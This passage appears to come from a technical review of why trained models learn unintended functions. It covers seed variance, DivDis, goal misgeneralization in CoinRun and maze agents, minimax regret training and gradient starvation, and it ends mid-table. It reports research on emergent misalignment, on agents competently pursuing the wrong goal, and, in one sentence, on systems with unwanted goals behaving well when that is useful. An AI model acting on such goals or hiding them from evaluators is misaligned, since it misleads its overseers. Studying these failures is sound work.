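Another objection is that the differences between copies might not be real. Jordan (2023) tested this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* by training networks on CIFAR-10 with 60,000 different seeds. Jordan explains that test scores would vary between runs even if every network had the same expected accuracy, because each network makes mistakes on somewhat different images, and a finite test set happens to include more of one network's mistakes than another's.

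Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If mistakes on different images are independent, the variance of the test error between runs is

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. Any excess over the prediction comes from real differences in quality between networks. Jordan estimates the standard deviation of those differences at only 0.033 points, so searching for a better random seed is almost useless. The quarter of networks that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by 0.02 points.

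However, fixing part of the randomness doesn't make training repeatable. Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen parameter by 1.001 at the start of training and left everything else the same. After a long training run, the altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. The networks had nearly equal overall accuracy.

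The noise explanation works much less well on shifted data. Jordan trained 1,000 smaller ResNets on ImageNet and estimated the standard deviation of their true accuracy:

| Test images | Standard deviation of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a close reproduction | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
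| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

So the networks really differed on unfamiliar images, but usually by a fraction of a point. The pixelated images in the earlier experiment are an extreme case. D'Amour and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.4 points on them, whereas independent mistakes could produce at most 0.18 points with 50,000 test images and an average accuracy of 19.7%.

Jordan also found that fine-tuning can be unstable on familiar data. In 1,000 runs of each model on a paraphrase recognition task, the standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for a smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for a larger one. The gender experiments used the larger version, but this instability doesn't seem to explain their results, because scores on their main tasks varied little and were only weakly related to the gender correlations.

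### What seeds change in language models

In newer research on language models, averages tend to be stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (2025) analyzed 50 pre-training runs, ten seeds at each of five model sizes up to 410 million parameters. Training followed much the same course in all but a few outlying runs. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compared three seeds on thousands of combinations of grammatical pattern and training setup. On a learning scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the best and worst seed had a median of 0.02 but exceeded 0.16 in a tenth of the combinations.

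Narrower measurements are less dependable. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training on artificial sequences before ordinary text helps a language model. Across three random seeds, the gain in average score on later tasks was between 1.7 and 1.9 points. The effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, so a researcher with only one run could have concluded either that the artificial sequences hurt grammar or that they helped.

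Seeds may also matter more for rare material. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. Larger models grew more alike late in training, while smaller ones did not. Models agreed more on frequent tokens and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare tokens and content words. High average agreement can therefore hide disagreement about uncommon subjects.

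Fine-tuning also adds variation. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, found that changing the seed noticeably altered both overall scores and individual predictions on two standard collections of language tasks. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning always made models more harmful, but harmfulness scores varied between seeds, in the most extreme case from 0.73 to 0.82. Randomness in generating the answers may account for some of that difference.

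*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Only 2 of 12 openly available models showed the effect consistently across seeds. Good behavior in a single fine-tuned copy is therefore weak evidence that the model and dataset are safe together.

The clearest parallel to case D comes from small models that learn to turn statements into questions. A model can turn "The dog will sleep" into "Will the dog sleep?" by moving either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "The dog that can bark will sleep", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that bark will sleep?" *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models with 80 seeds and tested them on such sentences.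 With some mixtures of training data, the scores clustered near 100% and near 0%, as expected if each model had learned one of the two rules.

*Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reported an earlier case, in which changing only the seed moved the accuracy of one type of network from 17% to 90% on a similar test. Some models don't settle on a rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that with some seeds, accuracy on the new sentences swung up and down throughout training, although training loss and same-source accuracy stayed steady. In such a run, the model's behavior also depends on when the developers stop training.

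### Training models to disagree

If several functions fit the data, developers can try to find them and then choose between them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give the example of photographs that always show cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could go by the animal and another by the background. A single labeled photograph of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

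Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called *heads*, each of which makes its own predictions. It needs labeled training data and unlabeled examples from the new setting, where the features no longer always go together. It minimizes

Σᵢ (error of head i on the labeled data) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ (penalty for an implausible mix of answers)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each part. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabeled examples, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about the other's. The last part prevents a head from giving the same answer to every new example.

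Rewarding disagreement directly would not work as well, because two heads can disagree every time while depending on the same feature. In the warehouse, one head could follow the background and another could always give the opposite answer on the new photographs. Their mutual information would be 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common answers. If shape and background are unrelated in the new photographs, a shape head and a background head agree half the time and have zero mutual information. The method favors low mutual information, and therefore heads that use different features.

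Next, the developers label a few of the new examples that the heads disagree on most and keep the head that gets the most of them right. They can also inspect saliency maps, which requires no new labels if the intended feature is easy to recognize.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds with every mismatched bird and background removed from the training data. Two ordinary networks trained independently had a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using new labels to choose between them raised that accuracy only to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis outperformed two other methods that used 128, including Kirichenko and colleagues' method of replacing a network's last layer.

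DivDis also did well on Camelyon17, where Miller and colleagues had found no reliable line. Its accuracy at a new hospital was 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that used unlabeled images. It did worse on the celebrity photographs, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers used group labels to tune it, but only 40.6% when they tuned it for average accuracy.

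The method depends on the unlabeled examples. If every new cow also stands on grass, the animal and background heads will make the same predictions for them. The method also doesn't resolve a structural conflict.

### When every copy agrees

The Waterbirds result also shows a weakness in the seed test. The training data allowed a function with a worst-group accuracy of at least 82.4%, but ordinary training produced networks with about 35%, and that figure varied little. Someone who retrained the network and looked only at the spread might conclude that the data left little room for another answer. Lee and colleagues attribute the agreement to a shared preference for simple functions. A new seed changes where training starts but doesn't remove that preference.

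Language models that write code show a similar effect when the ambiguity is in the request rather than the training data. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models incomplete descriptions of short programming tasks and collected several answers to each. On one set of tasks, all ten answers amounted to the same program for 50.3% to 73.0% of the incomplete descriptions, depending on the model. Developers who rely on conflicting answers to detect an unclear request would have had no warning in those cases.

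D'Amour and colleagues call their procedure conservative for this reason. They expect that varying other choices, such as the optimization method, the learning rate or how parameters are initialized, would uncover many more equally accurate functions. Even a wider search might miss the intended function. Differences between copies are therefore evidence of underspecification, but a lack of differences doesn't show that the data determine the answer. This applies to classifiers and also to agents, which may all have learned the same unintended goal.

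If developers suspect that a model relies on a particular feature, they can train another model without it to test whether other features work as well, as in the kidney experiment. In case E, if the warehouse masks the background in its training and test photographs, a new model can still score 100% by using the shape.

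## When does a capable system pursue a goal that merely fitted its training?

A system can fail in a new setting by losing its skills, which is a capability failure, or by keeping them and pursuing an unintended goal, which is goal misgeneralization. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) credit two 2019 works, one by Hubinger and colleagues and one by Mikulik, with perhaps the first explicit statement of this distinction.

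Mikulik divided robustness into how well a system's capabilities hold up outside the training distribution and how well its objective does. A delivery robot in an unfamiliar city might drive well to the right address, drive badly toward the right address, or drive well to the wrong one. If it crashes at the first corner, nobody can tell which address it was heading for. The usual measure of robustness, the loss of reward between the old setting and the new one, combines the two kinds. It also implies that more robustness is always better, which Mikulik disputed. If the objective doesn't carry over, a system that also loses its capabilities may do less damage than one that keeps them.

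### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by two conditions. The system earns little reward in the new setting, and its behavior there looks more like that of an *agent* pursuing some goal than that of a *device* following a fixed table of responses. The comparison uses the probability of a path τ through the environment under each description:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

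p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here R ranges over possible goals, d over possible tables, and η is the weight each gets in advance. The behavior counts as goal-directed if p_agt is larger on average.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, using paths they constructed by rule. A lower number in the middle columns means the description makes the path more probable.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of an agent |
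|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Straight to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| At random, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The path to the old position is about 8 million times as probable under the agent description as under the device description, so the method can distinguish a misdirected agent from a broken one, at least on a small grid. In a video game, the possible goals are hard to list and weight sensibly, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. Langosco and colleagues therefore inferred goals in their game experiments by watching what the agents did.

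Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of the *intended* task in the new setting, at least after a little tuning. Without that tuning, its behavior must be inconsistent with the intended goal and consistent with some other goal. "Consistent" means only that an observer could view the behavior as performing that task well. The system doesn't need to represent a goal internally or want to reach it.

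One of their examples is simple enough to check by hand. A program books flights for a customer called Alice by giving each flight a score:

score = θ_cost × cost + θ_stops × stops + θ_night × (1 if at night)

Alice's real preferences give price, stops and night flights the weights (−1, −5, −3), so Alice dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both training examples, Alice chose a nonstop night flight over alternatives with a stop. The weights (1, −5, 2) also predict both choices, but they favor expensive night flights. A program that happens to learn these weights can later pick the worst flight available. It is still capable of booking what Alice wants, because changing two numbers would fix it. If Alice wanted the fewest daytime flights, no choice of the three weights would be enough, and Shah and colleagues would call the program incapable of the task.

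The definitions can disagree about a system that goes confidently to the wrong place because it can't recognize the right one. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralization, while Shah and colleagues would first ask how much retraining the system needs. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives a newer definition, which requires the agent to be capable both in its training environment and on the new distributions, where it pursues the wrong goal.

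### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues ran their main experiments on modified games from Procgen, a collection in which programs generate the levels. They usually trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps.

In CoinRun, the coin lay at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers then put it in random reachable places, the agents still got past enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Agents trained with different random seeds behaved the same way, like the warehouse classifiers in case E. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further.

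An agent running to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so the researchers also estimated how often a policy that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Even the agents that had never seen a misplaced coin missed it less often than that. But in a replication by Shah and colleagues, making the coin invisible barely changed the agent's score, which suggests that its remaining successes were accidents. Their agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level after training with coins scattered over only the last fifth of it.

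A maze game gave a similar result. Agents trained with cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect guide.

In a second maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agent could not rely on the line's position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines rather than yellow objects, and the training mazes were consistent with both goals.

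The *keys and chests* game rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of a game trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many keys it was carrying.

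### Agents that create their own new setting

A setting can also change because of what the agent does. Shah and colleagues built a small grid world with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple earned one point, a collision with a monster lost one, and a shield destroyed the monster that hit it. They trained some agents on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. When these agents played 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters early on. Shields then had no value, but the agents kept collecting them at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced a world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

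The 25-step agents collected more shields and fewer apples than they should have, which put their behavior somewhere between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. Their training also contained evidence of the intended goal, since apples earned points and shields never did. The same is true of keys and chests. Unlike in case E, where both goals fitted the training reward equally well, the unintended goal in these two cases fitted it only approximately, but that was enough for the agents to learn it.

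In another grid world, which had no separate test phase, an agent kept learning while it earned a point for each tree it chopped. At each step, a new tree appeared with a probability of about 9% if one tree was left, but only one in a million if none was. At first the agent was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned more points, and that experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". It then cleared all the trees from most of its environments and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave small groups of trees alone. When the researchers set the regrowth rate on bare ground to zero, the trees never came back. One could equally describe the overchopping as unfinished learning, although the agent had no chance to finish learning in the version without regrowth.

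### A misleading partner and a redundant question

Most of these experiments were designed to produce the failure, but *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that arose by accident. In earlier research on learning from others, an agent had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for reaching the correct next sphere and lost reward for a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the expert.

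The researchers then swapped the expert for an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it too, skillfully avoiding obstacles while losing reward at one sphere after another. Its inputs included the reward it had just received, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The same agent can therefore show goal misgeneralization after one change and a capability failure after another.

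A language model can show a similar pattern without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, a prompt containing ten worked dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as x + y − 3. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknown variables and then gave the answer. For new expressions with one or three unknowns, the model generally asked the right number of questions. For expressions with none, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The instructions were to answer once all the values were known, but the ten examples also fitted a rule of asking at least one question first. The definition by Shah and colleagues allows this rule to be described as either a goal or a formatting habit, and calling it a goal adds little.

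### Why this is neither overfitting nor a wrong reward

An agent that overfits does worse on new levels from the same source. Cobbe and colleagues still found some overfitting in CoinRun with 16,000 training levels, but Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000, and these agents handled unfamiliar obstacles well even when the coin was in a new place. Langosco and colleagues list varied training as a precondition for goal misgeneralization. Without it, agents tend to memorize sequences of actions and then lack the skill to pursue any goal in a new level. Training on another 100,000 levels with the coin at the end would make the agent better at reaching the end.

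The reward was also right, since it gave ten points for the coin wherever the coin was. One can check a reward by using it to score the unwanted behavior. An agent that runs past the coin scores badly on its original reward. The boat that circled in a lagoon, however, outscored human players, so its reward was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the two problems in the same way. Its example of a wrong goal specification is an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at producing correct answers.

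Training lacked situations in which the right reward would have made a difference, so Shah and colleagues describe the feedback as underspecified rather than incorrect.

### How a capable agent can do worse than a random one

The sphere-visiting agent scored far below a random policy when its partner was the anti-expert, because its skill let it follow the partner to many wrong spheres. Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing, or acting randomly, would usually score 0 or 1. Suppose, to simplify, that every wrong sphere subtracts one point. A skilled agent that follows its partner to 20 wrong spheres loses 20 points, while an agent that moves at random might touch two spheres in the same time and lose at most two points.

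As in case E, a score well below chance is good evidence that a system is competently following some rule, but a score above chance is not evidence against this. In CoinRun, for example, no outcome scores below zero, and an agent that runs to the right occasionally hits the coin, whereas one pressing buttons at random would probably not get past the first few obstacles. How much harm a wrong goal does depends on what the environment allows. Langosco and colleagues argue that an incapable system can cause only accidents, while a capable one with the wrong goal can use its skills to cause arbitrarily bad states.

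### Which goal did the CoinRun agent learn?

Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two goals. The agent might be trying to move as far right as it can, or to reach the tall wall that the coin always lay beside. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time, which supports the first explanation.

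The training method complicates this answer because it produces two linked components. The *actor* chooses the moves, and the *critic* predicts future reward, which guides the actor's training. Across 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the critic's prediction peaked just before the agent reached the wall and fell after the agent passed through it. Neither component had thus learned to value the coin. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, so a statement about "the agent's goal" has to specify which component it describes.

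The agent may not register coins at all. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy to decide when a CoinRun agent should hand control to an expert. When this policy received the raw image, it called the expert 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. When it received only the agent's internal features, it called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features don't represent the coin. This evidence is indirect. Many coins lay on ledges, where calling for help already worked well, so even if the features contained a weak signal of the coin, using it would have improved the second policy little.

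If they are right, it is less obvious that the standard example of goal misgeneralization meets Shah and colleagues' capability condition. To collect coins, the agent would first have to learn to detect them. It could reuse its running and jumping skills, so it would probably still learn much faster than a new agent, but these experiments did not measure this.

A goal with enough exceptions will fit any behavior, so a stricter test is whether a simple account of the goal predicts choices that weren't used to construct it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that a single score per object correctly predicted, for 89.7% of held-out pairs, which object maze agents would choose more often.

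### Competing influences in the maze agent

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied the internals of one of the cheese-seeking agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the maze's top right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 new mazes in which the cheese was outside that block and there was a *decision square*, where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate.

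The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the others it usually headed for the corner, though in some it reached neither. A simple statistical model predicted whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances, such as the distance from the decision square to the cheese. It was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always predicting "cheese". Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to get there. Since straight-line distance doesn't affect the length of the trip once the number of steps is fixed, the sight of nearby cheese apparently attracted the agent.

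The researchers examined 128 *channels* about halfway through the 3.5-million-parameter network. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of them, high values appeared where the cheese was. To test whether these 11 channels affected behavior, the team replaced their values with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

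The researchers could also steer the agent. Raising one of the 32,768 values in that layer often sent it toward the corresponding part of the maze, as if cheese lay there, though this could not send the agent everywhere. They then computed how the layer's values differed with and without the cheese. Subtracting that difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, while adding it had no effect. They computed a similar adjustment for the top right corner. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese adjustment and adding the corner one still worked when the researchers did both at once.

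Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context and represents them redundantly, in parts that can be adjusted separately. So it is too simple to say that this agent learned to go to the corner. The intended goal was present in the network and often determined the agent's behavior. In CoinRun, by contrast, the coin seemed to be missing from the agent's features. A developer might repair the first kind of agent by strengthening an influence that already exists, but an agent that doesn't register the target has to learn to recognize it.

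### Language models that keep the skill

Barzdukas and colleagues built a case in which the model certainly keeps the skill. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, on example answers to multiple-choice questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Half the answers came from a character, Alice, who answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. The other half came from Bob, who did the reverse. The trained model answered as each character about equally often.

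The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labeled A, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to zero, even though the questions differed only in their label. The model now almost always answered as Alice. When the researchers trained on B instead, the model likewise came to answer as Bob, and accuracy on A fell to zero.

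Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of fixed behaviors π_i with weights w_i. If behavior i earns an average reward r_i in training, and the whole mixture earns r̄, then training changes the quantity η_i that controls its weight at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄)

Training gradually eliminates behaviors that earn below-average reward. If two behaviors tie for the highest reward, the gap between them widens in favor of the one that started with the larger weight. This happens whatever either would do in other situations, because the reward contains no information about those situations.

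In another experiment, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's performance on that year's tasks, but it still underperformed on those from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 tasks did not help with 2027, so regular retraining would always have been a year late. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately trained the refusals into the model, so the experiments show that a correct reward can select such behavior, but not how often it arises naturally.

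It is hard even to recognize a goal in a language model that nobody has prepared in this way. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, move through small grids toward a goal square. Some grids contained a key but no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts and picked up the useless key in 17%. Of its wrong moves, 75% were toward the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the key in 67.3% of attempts.

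Calling this bias toward keys a goal would exaggerate it, because the model nearly always went on to the right square in the simpler grids. It resembles the maze agent's mixed influences more than a single wrong objective. Arghal and colleagues also point out that behavior alone can mislead, since a system may fail because it lacks the ability, and a system with unwanted goals may behave well when that is useful to it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) addresses the first problem by estimating a model's capabilities from subtasks and then measuring how fully the model uses them on the whole task.

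### Training where the goals come apart

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough in CoinRun, but that figure doesn't apply generally. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyze why a small share of informative levels can fail. Let α be the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an unintended one call for different behavior, and scale rewards so that each level is worth at most 1. A policy that follows the unintended goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average reward is within some small ε of the best possible. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore end with the policy that follows the unintended goal.

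Their alternative is to train against the worst case. The *regret* of a policy π on a level θ is the reward it misses there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected reward. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs to an empty corner, the adversary can keep presenting mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In principle, a policy that sees the whole level can have zero regret everywhere. One that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret therefore loses at most ε on any mix of levels, including mixes it will meet only in deployment.

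The tests used three grid worlds. With ordinary training, goal misgeneralization in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and a version of keys and chests persisted until about 10% of the levels were informative. In a third world, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough to avoid it. All the adversarial methods avoided it in the corner maze with 1% informative levels, and some needed fewer.

But an adversary has to estimate regret, which requires knowing how well an agent could have done. One method used the agent's best score so far on the level. In keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated how much reward the agent was missing, and the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training. When given the best possible score instead, the same adversary succeeded in all three worlds, even with one informative level in 100,000.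 Computing that score is feasible for a small maze but not for most real tasks.

The guarantee also assumes that developers can generate the informative situations and that the reward is correct in them. An adversary that could only choose among levels with the cheese in the corner would have no informative levels to choose. An adversary that could edit levels to move the cheese prevented the failure even when the original training set contained no informative levels.

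If developers can't produce such situations before deployment, the agent could ask for help when it meets one. Trinh and colleagues had a CoinRun agent call an expert whenever it was unsure which action to take. This always improved its score, but it usually called at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal has little reason to be uncertain on the way there. Calling at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some of those calls came before the agent passed the coin.

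## Why does training settle on one fitting function and not another?

Every CoinRun agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run right. Chasing the coin would have earned the same reward on those levels, so the choice must have come from the agents' inductive bias.

### Why examples alone never settle it

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* illustrates the problem with the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone observes it before a certain time, say the start of 2030, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but the two rules imply different colors for an emerald first observed in 2031.

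Which rule looks simpler depends on the language used to state it, and the emeralds don't determine the language. The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start from "green" and "blue", so the date isn't a good reason to reject it. Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before 2030 and green otherwise. People who grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2030, and otherwise bleen", so to them green would be the odd concept with a date in it.

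The *no-free-lunch theorems* formalize this. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. On each of three mornings, someone predicts from the previous days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule is wrong half the time on average, even one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

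The theorem still applies when we compare methods on held-out data. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists with the same favorite learning algorithms, one of whom chooses between the algorithms by testing each on data left out of training. The theorem gives no reason in advance to prefer that scientist's conclusions over the other's.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept from the theorems that any procedure that takes only data and returns a conclusion must have an inductive bias. A particular bias can still be a good one for the world the procedure works in. They reject the inference, drawn by some researchers, that all learning algorithms are equally good. They argue that it depends on treating every possible world as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. In the example, knowing that the oatmeal was tasty on two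 mornings would then not help predict whether it will be tasty on the third.

### A preference for simple functions

Simplicity is the most general bias proposed. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure it by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Almost all random sequences are about as complex as they can be, and at most about one in a million can be compressed by 21 bits or more. Real datasets compress far better than that, so they are very unlike the datasets that make up most of the average in the no-free-lunch theorems.

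Goldblum and colleagues argue that neural networks share this preference for low complexity. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was exponentially more likely to generate number sequences with short descriptions, and larger versions had a stronger preference. Untrained language models with random parameters also favored simple sequences. The researchers also rearranged tables of data on airline delays and online advertising into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalized, so their bias is useful beyond images.

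This explains why a network trained on photographs usually learns something that works on new photographs. It helps much less in predicting which of two simple rules the network will learn, such as "gray background means square" or "four corners means square". A network's architecture and earlier training act as a language in which some rules are shorter than others, though nobody can measure the lengths directly. This effect of architecture is why the fully connected network sorted stars and moons by location, a shortcut that a convolutional network could not have learned.

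### What is quick to learn can crowd out the rest

A feature can also win because the network learns it first. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) explains how an early feature can stop a network from learning others. Training adjusts parameters along the *gradient*, the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For a task with two classes, the usual loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where m measures how strongly the network's output favors the correct label. The strength of the example's push on the network is 1/(1 + e^m). At the start, when m is 0, the push is 0.5. Once m reaches 5, it is only 0.0067, about 75 times weaker.

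Suppose the warehouse classifier in case E learns the background first. It soon classifies every photograph correctly and confidently, so m is large for all of them and they barely change the weights any further. The object's outline also predicts the label, but learning it would reduce the error very little. In case C, 5% of photographs have a misleading background, and these continue to change the weights substantially. The network may then learn the outline, or it may just memorize those photographs.

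*Gradient Starvation* demonstrates the effect with points on a plane. When a straight line couldn't quite separate the two classes, a small network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and vertical positions. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, leaving a narrow gap that a vertical line could pass through. The network now used only the horizontal position, even with longer training, a penalty on large parameters, or a different optimization method.

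The formal definition compares trained networks. Let s_i be the strength of feature i in the data and z_j* the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

*Gradient Starvation* proves that when two features overlap and differ in strength, strengthening one makes the network respond less to the other. The proof applies to a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its parameters. For ordinary networks, the paper provides experiments but no proof.

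An earlier experiment, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), made the stronger feature obvious by brightening every training photograph of a dog and darkening every one of a cat. Tests on unaltered photographs showed that the network had used brightness alone.

Starvation can help prevent overfitting if the dominant feature also works in deployment, because the network ignores weaker features. For cases where starvation is harmful, *Gradient Starvation* proposes replacing the penalty on large parameters with a penalty on large outputs, which discourages the network from becoming more and more confident on the basis of one feature. In the example with points on a plane, the output penalty restored the curved boundary. The penalty only encourages the network to use more features, though, and can't identify the one that the designers want.

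### Early goals that survive later training

Brown and Young studied the same kinds of preference in agents that pursue goals. Their main analysis covered 108 agents trained in small mazes. Each maze contained one goal object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross, and the agent earned a point for reaching it. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The other 96 trained on one object and then on a second, which was sometimes the same as the first.

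The researchers then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 attempts. They did this for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colors or shapes that no agent had met in training. Nothing in training had rewarded a consistent order of preference. To find out whether the agents had one anyway, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, with

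probability of choosing A over B = 1/(1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

These scores produced the 89.7% accuracy mentioned earlier. Brown and Young fitted them to three quarters of the pairs at a time and tested them on the rest, where guessing would be right about half the time.

Shape usually influenced the choice more than color, so an agent trained on a red cross tended to favor other crosses over other red objects. Of all the features, the cross had the most influence and black the least. After training on a second object, agents still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, agents valued it more, and valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young compare this to gradient starvation.

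A method called *latent policy gradients* is designed to predict such preferences from the training history alone. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers. In the simplest version, each number is the value of one color or shape, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a target value.

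Suppose the target is 4, every value starts at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a black cross, it starts with a value of 2 because it is a cross. Training adds the missing 2 points, one to black and one to cross. The table shows the final values for this order and for the reverse.

| Training history | Red | Black | Cross |
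|---|---|---|---|
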